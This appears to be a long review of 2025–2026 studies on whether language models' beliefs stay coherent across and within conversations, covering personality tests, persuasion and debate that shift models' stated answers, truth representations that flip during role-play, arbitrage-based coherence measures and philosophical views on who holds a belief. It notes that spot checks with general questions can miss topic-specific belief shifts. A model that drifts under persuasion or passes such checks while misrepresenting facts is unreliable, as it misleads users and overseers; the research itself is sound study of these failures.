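### A personality test with the earlier answers kept

Researchers had usually given a model each item of a personality questionnaire in a fresh context. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared this with a single conversation in which all earlier items and answers stayed in the context. They gave seven models from 2022 to 2024 a 120-item test of five personality traits, with five answer options ranging from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate".

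The test was run three times under each arrangement, with some detail varied between runs, such as the order of the options. An item counted as consistent if it got the same score in all three runs. When the options were reordered, GPT-4-Turbo scored 45% of items consistently with each item in its own context, and 91% with the earlier answers kept. When the items were paraphrased, the figures were 54% and 85%. Keeping the earlier answers increased consistency for most combinations of model and variation, but there were clear exceptions. When the instructions were reworded, keeping the earlier answers made GPT-4-Turbo less consistent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested separately, fell from 64% to 14% when they were kept.

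The score compares separate conversations (runs), and a higher score means that they resembled one another more. It doesn't measure whether the answers within one conversation fit together. Sandhan and colleagues looked at that separately, using pairs of items. The models usually gave similar answers to items with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others". They had trouble with opposites such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say", where agreeing with one should mean disagreeing with the other.

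Their explanation is that earlier answers serve as examples of how to answer. To test how far this goes, they rewrote the history so that every earlier answer was the neutral option, which the models had chosen only two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. The answers from Gemini and Llama were perfectly consistent with the conversation, but they showed only that the models were ready to continue the pattern.

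Keeping the real answers in the context also shifted the models' scores from those they gave when answering each item separately. The largest shifts were in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, two of the models that history had generally made more consistent. These shifts don't necessarily make the scores worse, since keeping the history brought the same two models' scores slightly closer to human ratings when they played fictional characters.

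### Away from the fresh answer

In these questionnaires, the accumulated text consists of answers to the test. Ordinary conversations also contain arguments, documents and search results. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how models' beliefs shifted after four kinds of activity. They asked a model a question, had it complete a task that filled its context, and asked the same question again.

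Two of the tasks were meant to change the model's position. In the debate task, two models took opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince the other with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. These tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety concerns, each run three times. The other two tasks were not meant to persuade. The model either read long political texts, up to 80,000 words, or researched a topic online. These tasks used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

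Geng and colleagues counted how often the stated answer changed. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side, and counted how often those choices changed. The table gives the percentage that changed, with stated answers first and actions second. The persuasion column gives results for the technique of supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
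|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

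GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated answers after a debate and almost none after research. Research changed so few partly because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries in the context instead of whole texts.

These percentages include every changed answer, even those that would have changed if the model had simply been asked again. Chance can't have changed many of GPT-5's answers to the political questions, or the research figure would be higher than 1.7%. But that doesn't rule out a larger role for chance in the debates, which used different questions, including safety requests on which two models had disagreed. A separate measurement does support a real effect, since GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its initial side after a debate, on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance also wouldn't explain why stated answers moved toward the politics of the text in the reading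 results.

It is less clear which part of the context causes the shift in answers. During a debate, the context contains the model's own arguments as well as its opponent's, so the shift could come from self-commitment, persuasion or both. For the reading task, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each question and saw no consistent reduction in the shift. They conclude that the broad framing of a text matters more than its specific information. But when Grok 4 read conservative texts, the shift was 90% with the full text, with the 200 most relevant sentences masked, and with only those sentences present. Since either part was enough on its own, this case doesn't show that framing matters more than information.

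A model's internal state might stay steady even when its stated answers change. Earlier work had found directions inside language models that separate true statements from false ones, much as Armstrong's direction separates a past "Yes" from a past "No". In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning as the context grows. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

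They located the direction with simple yes-or-no questions about science and about the model itself, each paired with both its right and its wrong answer. The first version failed an easy test. After an instruction that today was "opposite day", wrong answers scored as factual. They therefore included opposite-day examples when fitting a second version, so that it would follow the facts even when the model was answering backwards. For a set of questions, they then computed a margin:

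$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the factuality score of a question paired with an answer, $a_i^{+}$ is the right answer, and $a_i^{-}$ is the wrong one. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the model represents the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

Then they replayed conversations written elsewhere as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both cases the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly where it was. The model's answers followed the same pattern. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

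| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

An overseer who spot-checked the chakras conversation with general knowledge questions would have found 95% of the answers correct.

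Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than a lasting change of belief. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the representation flipped with each change of speaker. Adding a single exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies partly reversed the shift in the chakras conversation. Clearly labelled science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had supposedly made the claims itself. The study covers only a few conversations, most chosen to be extreme. It also reads the representation after the answer token, so it does not show that the flipped representation causes the wrong answers.

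### Two orderly conversations that disagree

The model in the earlier example answers "yes" to one wording of a question with probability 0.7 and, within a chat, repeats its first answer 98% of the time. Suppose two users, in separate chats, each ask it that wording and then the other. In about 40% of such cases ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.98^2$), one user gets "yes" to both wordings and the other gets "no" to both. Keeping the first answer in the context removes nearly all the disagreement within a chat, but only reduces disagreement between chats on the second wording from 48% to 43%.

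Experiments support some parts of this example better than others. Armstrong shows that one yes or no changes a model's answers to other questions, but he inserted that yes or no himself, and the change was often away from agreement. Huang and Zhang show that current commercial models tend to keep an answer already in the conversation, but their test asks a single question twice. The claim that whole conversations settle into rival coherent accounts is still an inference from these two results. To test it, an experimenter would have to let a model generate its first answer freely, ask it a series of linked questions, and compare the finished conversations.

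The three complete runs in *CAPE* come closest to such a test, and for most models they suggest the opposite, because keeping the history made separate conversations more alike. In most of those tests the temperature was 0 and the items came in the same order, so the conversations began similarly. When the runs differed in temperature, history raised the share of identical scores from 71% to 90% for GPT-4-Turbo but lowered it from 40% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping earlier answers can apparently make conversations more or less alike, depending on the model and perhaps on how similarly the conversations begin.

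Conversations that begin differently are more likely to diverge. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B produced different personality profiles when Sandhan and colleagues changed the order of the items. Geng and colleagues found that conservative and progressive texts shifted the same model's answers in opposite directions, so two users who had supplied different texts could get contradictory answers about gun control. The belief-shift measure does not show whether the answers within each user's chat are consistent with one another, because it compares each answer only with the model's earlier answer to the same question.

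## The same questions asked together and asked separately

An experimenter can compare the two forms of coherence directly by asking a model the same linked questions both in one context and in separate ones. Filbry and colleagues did this and found that most of Gemini's contradictions disappeared when they asked the questions in the same chat. Andrews and Sarkar measure how far a model's answers would have to change to be consistent, which a count of contradictions doesn't show. They treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate how much a bettor could make from them.

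### What a bettor could earn

They show a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and ask it about the next day's return. They measure returns in units of the stock's recent standard deviation, roughly its typical daily movement, and divide them into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1. A question can cover one range or any combination, such as "between −1 and 1". This gives 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one.

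Write $p_i$ for the model's probability of event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens when the return lands in range $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor puts a stake $b_i$ on each event, where a negative stake means selling the bet instead of buying it. If the return lands in range $j$, each bet gains $b_i(M_{ij} - p_i)$. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst outcome as good as possible:

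$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

This is the arbitrage profit, which is above zero exactly when a Dutch book exists. Without the limit on the total stake, a bettor with a sure profit could make it as large as they liked by scaling up every bet by the same factor.

A bettor can profit from the probabilities in the earlier stock example, which were 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the ranges on either side of 0 and 0.8167 for the two combined. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, which together cost 0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one narrow ticket pays the third that the bettor owes on the wide one. If it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in both cases.

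In general, the highest guaranteed profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent. If the return follows a coherent set of probabilities $q$, the bettor's average gain is $\sum_i b_i(q_i - p_i)$. Since the stakes add up to at most 1, this can't exceed the largest single difference between $q_i$ and $p_i$. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average gain, so no Dutch book can guarantee more than the largest change needed to reach $q$. The minimax theorem shows that the highest guaranteed profit equals this change when $q$ is the nearest coherent set. In the example, raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes the forecasts coherent.

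For an event and its complement, a bettor's profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. Gemini's probabilities for a blockade of Taiwan and for no blockade, 35% and 88%, add up to 1.23, so the bettor would make 0.115.

In the main experiment, each of the 14 questions goes to its own session, as questions from different users would, so the profit measures coherence across contexts. Any agreement among the answers has to come from the weights and the text that all the sessions share.

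GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit of the fifteen models, 0.0021, which is what an event and its complement would produce if their probabilities added up to about 1.004. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994, equivalent to a sum of about 1.40. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most about a fortieth of GPT-OSS-120B's average. That model's profit also varied across the 100 combinations of stock and date, reaching 0.001 on 48 of them and 0.01 on only six.

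The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, a difference of about 10%, while their incoherence differed a hundredfold. The rankings by accuracy and by coherence largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but several of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

Incoherence also grew when the questions had more ways to conflict. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events about two stocks. In the "linked" sets, four events split another event into parts, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the four events came from different splits, so no such sum applied. The average profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a version that used two days instead of two stocks. These differences are small,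 but about the size of GPT-OSS-120B's entire profit on the original 14 events.

These results all concern stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar warn that they may not carry over to other subjects. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found the same kind of failure in questions about short texts. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items to which exactly one of three labels applies. When they asked about each label in a separate request, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. When they asked which label applies, Jev returned a single distribution over the three, which adds up to 1 by design. The probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 between the two formats. Chance explains little of Jev's incoherence, since the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed 1 by about five times as much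 as random variation between repeated answers would produce.

### Fourteen events in one query

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query. What remained was about the size that rounding would produce. They also tried putting two events in each query. Incoherence fell significantly when the two were an event and its complement. When the two were only loosely related, either overlapping or excluding each other, incoherence rose significantly above its level for single questions.

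So adding a second question to the context doesn't by itself help. If the second question is about the complement, the model has two probabilities to reconcile, because they must add up to 1. The probabilities of two overlapping events put little or no constraint on each other, and each answer now comes from a context with different extra text. Extra text did similar harm elsewhere in the study, where adding a second stock's returns to the prompt made forecasts of the same 14 events for the first stock less coherent.

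When a model sees all 14 events together, it can give coherent probabilities with little more than arithmetic. Every event is a combination of the four ranges, so the model can choose four probabilities that add up to 1 and get the other ten by addition. Its answers can be coherent even if those four probabilities are inaccurate or differ from the ones it gives when a user asks about a single event.

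The grouping result also comes from only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar had picked because it looked unusually coherent in early tests. Its average profit fell from 0.002 to nearly zero. We don't know whether a model that starts at 0.2 would improve as much.

Other changes to the prompt also affected coherence when each question was asked in its own session. Adding the number of past returns in each range made the answers more coherent. Adding instructions to count those returns, start from the proportions and then apply judgment made the answers much less coherent. A plausible reason is that the printed counts are the same in all 14 sessions, whereas the instructions require the model to count and apply judgment anew in each session. Naming the company made the forecasts somewhat less coherent, and adding a news headline about it made them much less coherent.

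Six of the seven irrelevant notes that Andrews and Sarkar tried also raised incoherence significantly, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The gut feeling of 70% and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" raised it the most.

A small shift in each answer can produce a large increase on this scale. Suppose a model starts from coherent forecasts, and the note about 70% leads it to move every answer 5% of the way toward 0.7. The probabilities of the four ranges then add up to 1.09. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each range is sure to make 0.0225, about eleven times GPT-OSS-120B's average without a note. A user who asked only one question would see nothing odd in an answer that had moved by two or three points.

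Andrews and Sarkar changed one thing at a time, so they did not combine the notes with the 14-event query. If they had, the note might have changed the four basic probabilities while the sums still held. The forecasts would then be coherent with one another but still depend on the user's mood.

### A belief alone and a belief beside a decision

People often want a probability to help them make a decision, and a model that advises them can be incoherent in two ways. Its probability can change when the decision is mentioned, and its advice can be inconsistent with the probability it gives. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured both in six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*.

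Yamin and colleagues wrote 200 cases from public datasets in 20 fields, including finance, medicine and education. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. The model first estimates the chance that the student will drop out, in a context that contains only the case, and they average five such estimates. In a fresh context, the model is given the same case and asked to state a probability again and decide whether to offer academic support.

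The prompt also gives the costs of both possible mistakes. Write $c_{FP}$ for the cost of acting when the event would not have happened, and $c_{FN}$ for the cost of holding back when it does. If the event has probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and holding back has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The two are equal at

$$p^{*} = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

and acting is the better choice above this threshold. In the student's case, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%.

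The costs have no bearing on whether this student will drop out, so the probability should not change when they appear. The *belief distortion error* is the average distance between the probability stated beside the decision and the one stated without it. Since neither context contains the other's answer, this measures across-context coherence. The *belief-conditional decision error* is the share of choices that conflict with the probability in the same response, so it measures within-context coherence. A model that puts the risk at 5% and offers support anyway makes a decision error, even if it put the risk at 40% in the other context. Conversely, a model's choice can fit the probability stated beside it even if that probability differs from the one in the other context. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, points out that a decision maker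 can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

Sampling alone would produce some distortion, because the second probability is a single random draw and the first is an average of five. If single answers have standard deviation $\sigma_C$ beside the decision and $\sigma_A$ without it, an undistorted model would still show an average distance of about

$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_A^2/5}$$

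With both standard deviations at 0.1, the floor is 0.087. Yamin and colleagues measure the floor by repeating prompts, then subtract its square from the square of the raw error and take the square root. A raw error of 0.20 would therefore leave an excess of 0.18.

Before any training, the models did badly on both measures. When they gave only a short answer, between a quarter and a half of each model's choices conflicted with the probability stated beside them. Evidently, models don't reliably stay coherent even within one response, at least when they are this small. The excess distortion was 0.16 to 0.24.

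With written reasoning, three of the larger models (Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B) made a choice that conflicted with their stated probability only 5% to 8% of the time, but their excess distortion was still 0.10 or more. A person who read only these responses would see probabilities and decisions that nearly always agree, and could not tell that the same model gives a different probability when nobody mentions costs.

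Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to reproduce, for each decision, the probability it had given without the costs and to make the choice that probability implies. They never used the true outcomes as targets, so the training aimed at coherence rather than accuracy.

To see whether the models had learned something general, the researchers kept five of the 20 fields out of the training data. They also described each decision in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase, a bet or a choice between a certain and an uncertain payment, and left out two of these framings in each round of training. In half of the rounds, they left out two closely related framings, so the model had seen nothing similar.

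Training on short answers reduced the excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12 for every model and every kind of test. Unfamiliar framings added at most 0.02 to it. In unfamiliar fields it doubled or tripled, but it stayed below its level before training. Decision errors also fell for every model. For five of the six, the error rate in unfamiliar fields was within three percentage points of the rate in familiar ones. But when training had included nothing like the framing, 16% to 43% of choices still conflicted with the stated probability. Keeping a belief stable and acting on it seem to be separate skills, since the first generalized better to new framings and the second to new fields.

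Training with written reasoning gave more mixed results. On familiar framings, the decision error rate fell below 2% for the three models that had already reasoned well. On framings unlike any in training, Gemma 4 E4B and the two larger Qwen models made more errors than they had with reasoning but no training. In two of the larger models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, training made beliefs little more stable than reasoning alone had.

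One reservation is that a model might have a reason to change its probability in the framings that involve bets and trades, because the odds someone offers can be evidence about an event. That reason doesn't apply to the cost of academic support.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probability of events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then asked it to bet on those events in a new prompt that gave the market's probability. A model that gave an event a higher probability than the market did should bet on it. No model chose the side implied by its earlier answer more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not.

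The market's price can't easily explain this. A model that believes an event is 70% likely and sees a price of 45% has reason to lower its estimate, but it should still bet the same way as long as its estimate stays above 45%. A general inability to bet doesn't explain it either, because all the models except Gemma 2 9B bet on the correct side of a coin toss with mispriced odds. The bets also stayed fairly consistent when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff the model was supposed to maximize, but they weren't the bets one would predict from the models' separately stated beliefs.

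### One statement inside another

A person can't be more likely to be both a truck driver and a birdwatcher than to be a truck driver. People often break this rule when a description makes the added detail seem fitting, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether models make this error more often when they judge the statements separately rather than together.

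The experiment used 20 short character sketches. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide to birds. Each sketch comes with a fitting statement A (he belongs to a birdwatching club) and a less likely statement B (he drives a long-haul truck). The models gave probabilities for A, B, "B and A" and "B or A", either in four independent calls or all in one call. The quantity of interest is the excess

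$$\Delta = P(A \text{ and } B) - P(B)$$

which should never be above zero. The table gives its average in percentage points, with the differences calculated before rounding.

| Model | Separate calls | One call | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.1 | −3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −1.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 |
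| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | −2.8 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.6 | −7.8 | 17.4 |

Jhang formally tested the difference in each of the first four rows and confirmed that it was above zero. But all four estimates are below 5 points, which the plan published before the experiment had set as the smallest difference that would matter. The much larger gaps for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B were not formally tested.

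These figures are averages in which positive and negative values offset each other, not rates of violation. If a model's excess is −5 for nine sketches and +20 for the tenth, the average is −2.5 despite one serious violation. The columns can also differ without any violation. A model with an excess of −1 for every sketch in separate calls and −4 in a single call would obey the rule both times. This could account for most of the difference in the first, second and fourth rows, where the average excess was already negative in separate calls.

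One advantage of averages over counts here is that random variation largely cancels out of them. Separate calls add this variation to each pair of probabilities, which would push some excesses above zero by chance and inflate a count of violations.

GPT-OSS-120B is surprisingly at the bottom of the table, since it was the most coherent of the fifteen models Andrews and Sarkar tested. The two studies accessed the model through different services and possibly with different settings. Even so, a model that is nearly coherent across sessions when it forecasts stock returns can apparently be far from coherent when it judges descriptions of people, so its result on one test is a poor guide to its result on the other.

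### Why answers given together fit together

The simplest explanation is that they share a random draw. Suppose a model's separate estimates for an event average 0.35 and those for its complement average 0.65, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. For two probabilities $p$ and $n$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(p+n) = \operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{Var}(n) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(p,n)$$

When the model answers the two questions separately, its answers are independent, so their covariance is zero and their sum typically differs from 1 by about 0.1. If it answers them together and gets the second number by subtracting the first from 1, the sum is exactly 1, but the first number is no more reliable than before.

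In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, either one per request or all in one request. When the model answered all of them in one request, each answer depended on the values it had already produced, so the answers fitted together into a curve. But these curves fit the given points less closely than separate answers did, and they could differ from one run to the next even when the model was confident in each. Warning the models that the points did not determine the curve's shape made separate answers more varied, as it should, but had much less effect on joint answers.

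A shared random draw can't explain much of the other evidence, though. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts hardly varied between repeated sessions, so there was little randomness to share. Averaging removes most of the randomness from Jhang's results.

Another explanation is that a joint prompt makes the constraint visible. A model given a question and its complement together can infer that the answers must add up to 1, and the contrast between the two kinds of pairs in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment supports this. But including the constraint in the prompt isn't always enough. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, every separate request listed all three labels and stated that exactly one applied, yet Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14. Neither Jev nor the open model they compared it with, Qwen3.8-27B with its thinking mode off, wrote out any reasoning that could have used this information.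 A model may also need its other answers in the context, not just the other questions. Showing GPT-OSS-120B all 14 events in every session but asking for only one probability each time would help distinguish these possibilities.

The most favourable reading is that asking related questions together prompts better reasoning. Andrews and Sarkar lean this way, suggesting that models may be capable of more coherent forecasts if induced to reason across events. If this reading is right, joint answers should be more accurate as well as more coherent. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) cautions that a combined question is a different reasoning task, so its tests ask about a statement and its negation in separate queries.

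Jhang tested how accurately four models assigned probabilities to three possible answers, exactly one of which was right, on problems where the correct probabilities were known. The models gave the three probabilities in one call with an instruction to make them add up to 100%, in one call without that instruction, or in three separate calls. After Jhang rescaled each set of three to add up to 100%, the average error was 8.7 percentage points for one call with the instruction, 7.4 for one call without it, and 7.0 for separate calls. The last two are too close to distinguish, but separate calls were clearly more accurate than one call with the instruction.

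Before rescaling, the average error was 8.4 points for separate answers and 7.6 for joint answers without the instruction. Rescaling reduced the error by 1.5 points for the separate answers but only 0.2 for the joint ones, which suggests that the separate totals were typically further from 100%, even though they averaged 100.3%. The joint answers were more accurate only before rescaling, so dividing the answers by their total was enough to remove that advantage.

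## Whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation

Gemini put the chance of a blockade at 35% in one chat and the chance of no blockade at 88% in another. Gemini contradicted itself only if a single thing gave both answers. If each chat has its own beliefs, two parties disagreed and neither contradicted itself. The two numbers can't both be right in either case, so a consistency check can detect an error without anyone deciding whose it is. Whether the belief belongs to the model or to one chat matters more when someone uses an answer from one chat to predict what the model will do in the next, because the prediction depends on something carrying over between them.

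### The weights, the conversation and the character

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if an observer can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes it is raining. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman think a system really has a belief if the hypothesis that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. Applying either account still requires specifying which system is meant.

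A belief could belong to the model, meaning the architecture and the weights. On this view, which *The Pando Problem* describes, every conversation run on the same weights belongs to one individual. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting it. First, a model in this sense is an abstract object, like a mathematical function, and need not be running anywhere. Second, it stays the same throughout a conversation, while whatever the user is talking to changes. Third, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. Goldstein and Lederman agree that one set of beliefs and desires doesn't predict a model's behavior well enough. The third reason is a claim about coherence across contexts, so experiments can test it, and it would lose force if models became more coherent.

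A particular piece of hardware is an even worse candidate. Successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many other conversations at the same time.

The remaining candidate for what holds a belief is the instance, the weights as they run on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to instances. Chalmers argues instead for the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. He does so because some products switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model, which ends one instance and starts another.

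Beckmann and Butlin think the switch matters more than that. While a model processes a token, it stores vectors that its attention heads use when processing later tokens. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 tokens). The stored vectors can carry something like an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the new line. A second model that took over halfway through the line would get the words but not the stored vectors, which only the first model's weights can use. It would have to compute its own, and might plan a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession.

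When the same model moves to another server, by contrast, it usually rebuilds nearly identical vectors from the transcript. Opening a new session is therefore not enough to meaningfully separate two instances. If a tester pastes in the whole first chat, the second session starts in almost the same state.

A belief could also belong to a persona, a stable character that the model can adopt in many conversations. Anthropic illustrates the idea with a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story, a model has to represent what each character believes, and their beliefs differ. So the same weights can represent conflicting beliefs even within one context, as long as those beliefs belong to different characters. Developers train chatbots to play a helpful assistant by default, but long conversations can lead the chatbots to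 play other characters.

Beckmann and Butlin develop two views from this. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in one conversation. On the *model-persona* view, a mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a persona's behavior, and every conversation with that persona is with the same mind. If training removed all the personas except the assistant, the second view would be the same as the view that the model itself holds the beliefs.

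Researchers tested how a persona persists between replies in a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They edited the stored vectors for the model's earlier replies but left the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". The persona therefore depends partly on the model's stored processing of its earlier replies, which is evidence of continuity within a conversation. This mechanism can't connect separate conversations, since no stored vectors pass between them.

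It is also unclear how many characters have beliefs of their own. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's internal separation of true from false could flip with the role it was playing. But Beckmann and Butlin cite other work in which models played historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely intact, which suggests that a model can speak as Charles Darwin without adopting his view of the facts.

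Suppose two users each tell the same persona about an event from after the model's training, and their reports are credible but incompatible. On the model-persona view, one mind then believes both reports, which is awkward. Beckmann and Butlin answer that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the different beliefs. That seems right for this case, where the two contexts contain different evidence. It doesn't help with the Taiwan case, where the only difference between the two chats was which way round the question was put. If the same assistant persona answered in both, then on this view a single mind contradicted itself.

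Some philosophers doubt that a model's beliefs have a lasting holder. Jonathan Birch argues that the steps of a model's computation are too weakly connected to add up to a persisting individual, and calls the partner in a conversation an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that these partners are real, because we can make rational sense of them as having beliefs that continue through a conversation. This argument defends continuity only within one context, so two separate chats could still involve two different partners.

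Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, approach the question from law, where a court may need to know which AI caused a harm. They deny that an AI's goals reliably belong to one model, instance or thread, since copies in a cluster may share goals or pursue conflicting ones. If beliefs are like goals in this respect, it makes more sense to ask how well an answer in one context predicts answers in another than to look for the one correct holder of a belief.

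### One hidden number for each case

Smolin and Wilder measure whether a model's answers to separate prompts reflect the same belief. Suppose a model reads a patient's profile and, in response to separate prompts, estimates the chance of kidney disease, decides whether to screen the patient, and accepts or declines a bet on the diagnosis. If the model acts as though it has a belief about this patient, a single probability of kidney disease should account for all three answers.

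They call that number $z$. It lies between 0 and 1, each case has its own, and nobody observes it directly. When the model states a probability, the statement varies randomly around $z$. When it makes a yes-or-no decision $j$, the log-odds of "yes" follow a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{\Pr(\text{no}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The ratio $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$ determines the tipping point, the value of $z$ at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply the decision changes there. With $\alpha_j = 2.8$ and $\beta_j = 2$, the tipping point is about 0.20, and a model with $z = 0.3$ answers "yes" 75% of the time. Increasing both parameters fivefold, to $\alpha_j = 14$ and $\beta_j = 10$, leaves the tipping point unchanged but makes the same model answer "yes" more than 99% of the time.

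Requiring $\beta_j$ to be positive means that a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction like this, we would learn nothing from the exercise, because the digits of a single number can encode any pattern of behavior.

The experiment covers 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judges whether a patient from a US health survey has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

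The model receives each case in 16 prompts. One asks for a numerical probability, two ask the model to choose among five levels of likelihood, and 13 ask for a decision. Each prompt repeats the full description of the case, and none contains the model's answer to another, so the experiment measures coherence across contexts.

Smolin and Wilder fit the lines on some of the cases and test them on others. For a new patient, they infer $z$ from the model's three judgments of likelihood and use it to predict the 13 decisions. They also infer $z$ from the decisions and use it to predict the judgments. They score the predictions with a concordance index, which is the fraction of pairs of cases the model answered differently that the prediction puts in the right order, with guessing scoring 0.5.

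For the most capable of the nine models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed the models' ranking on a general measure of capability. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or curves instead of straight lines, barely changed the predictions for any model.

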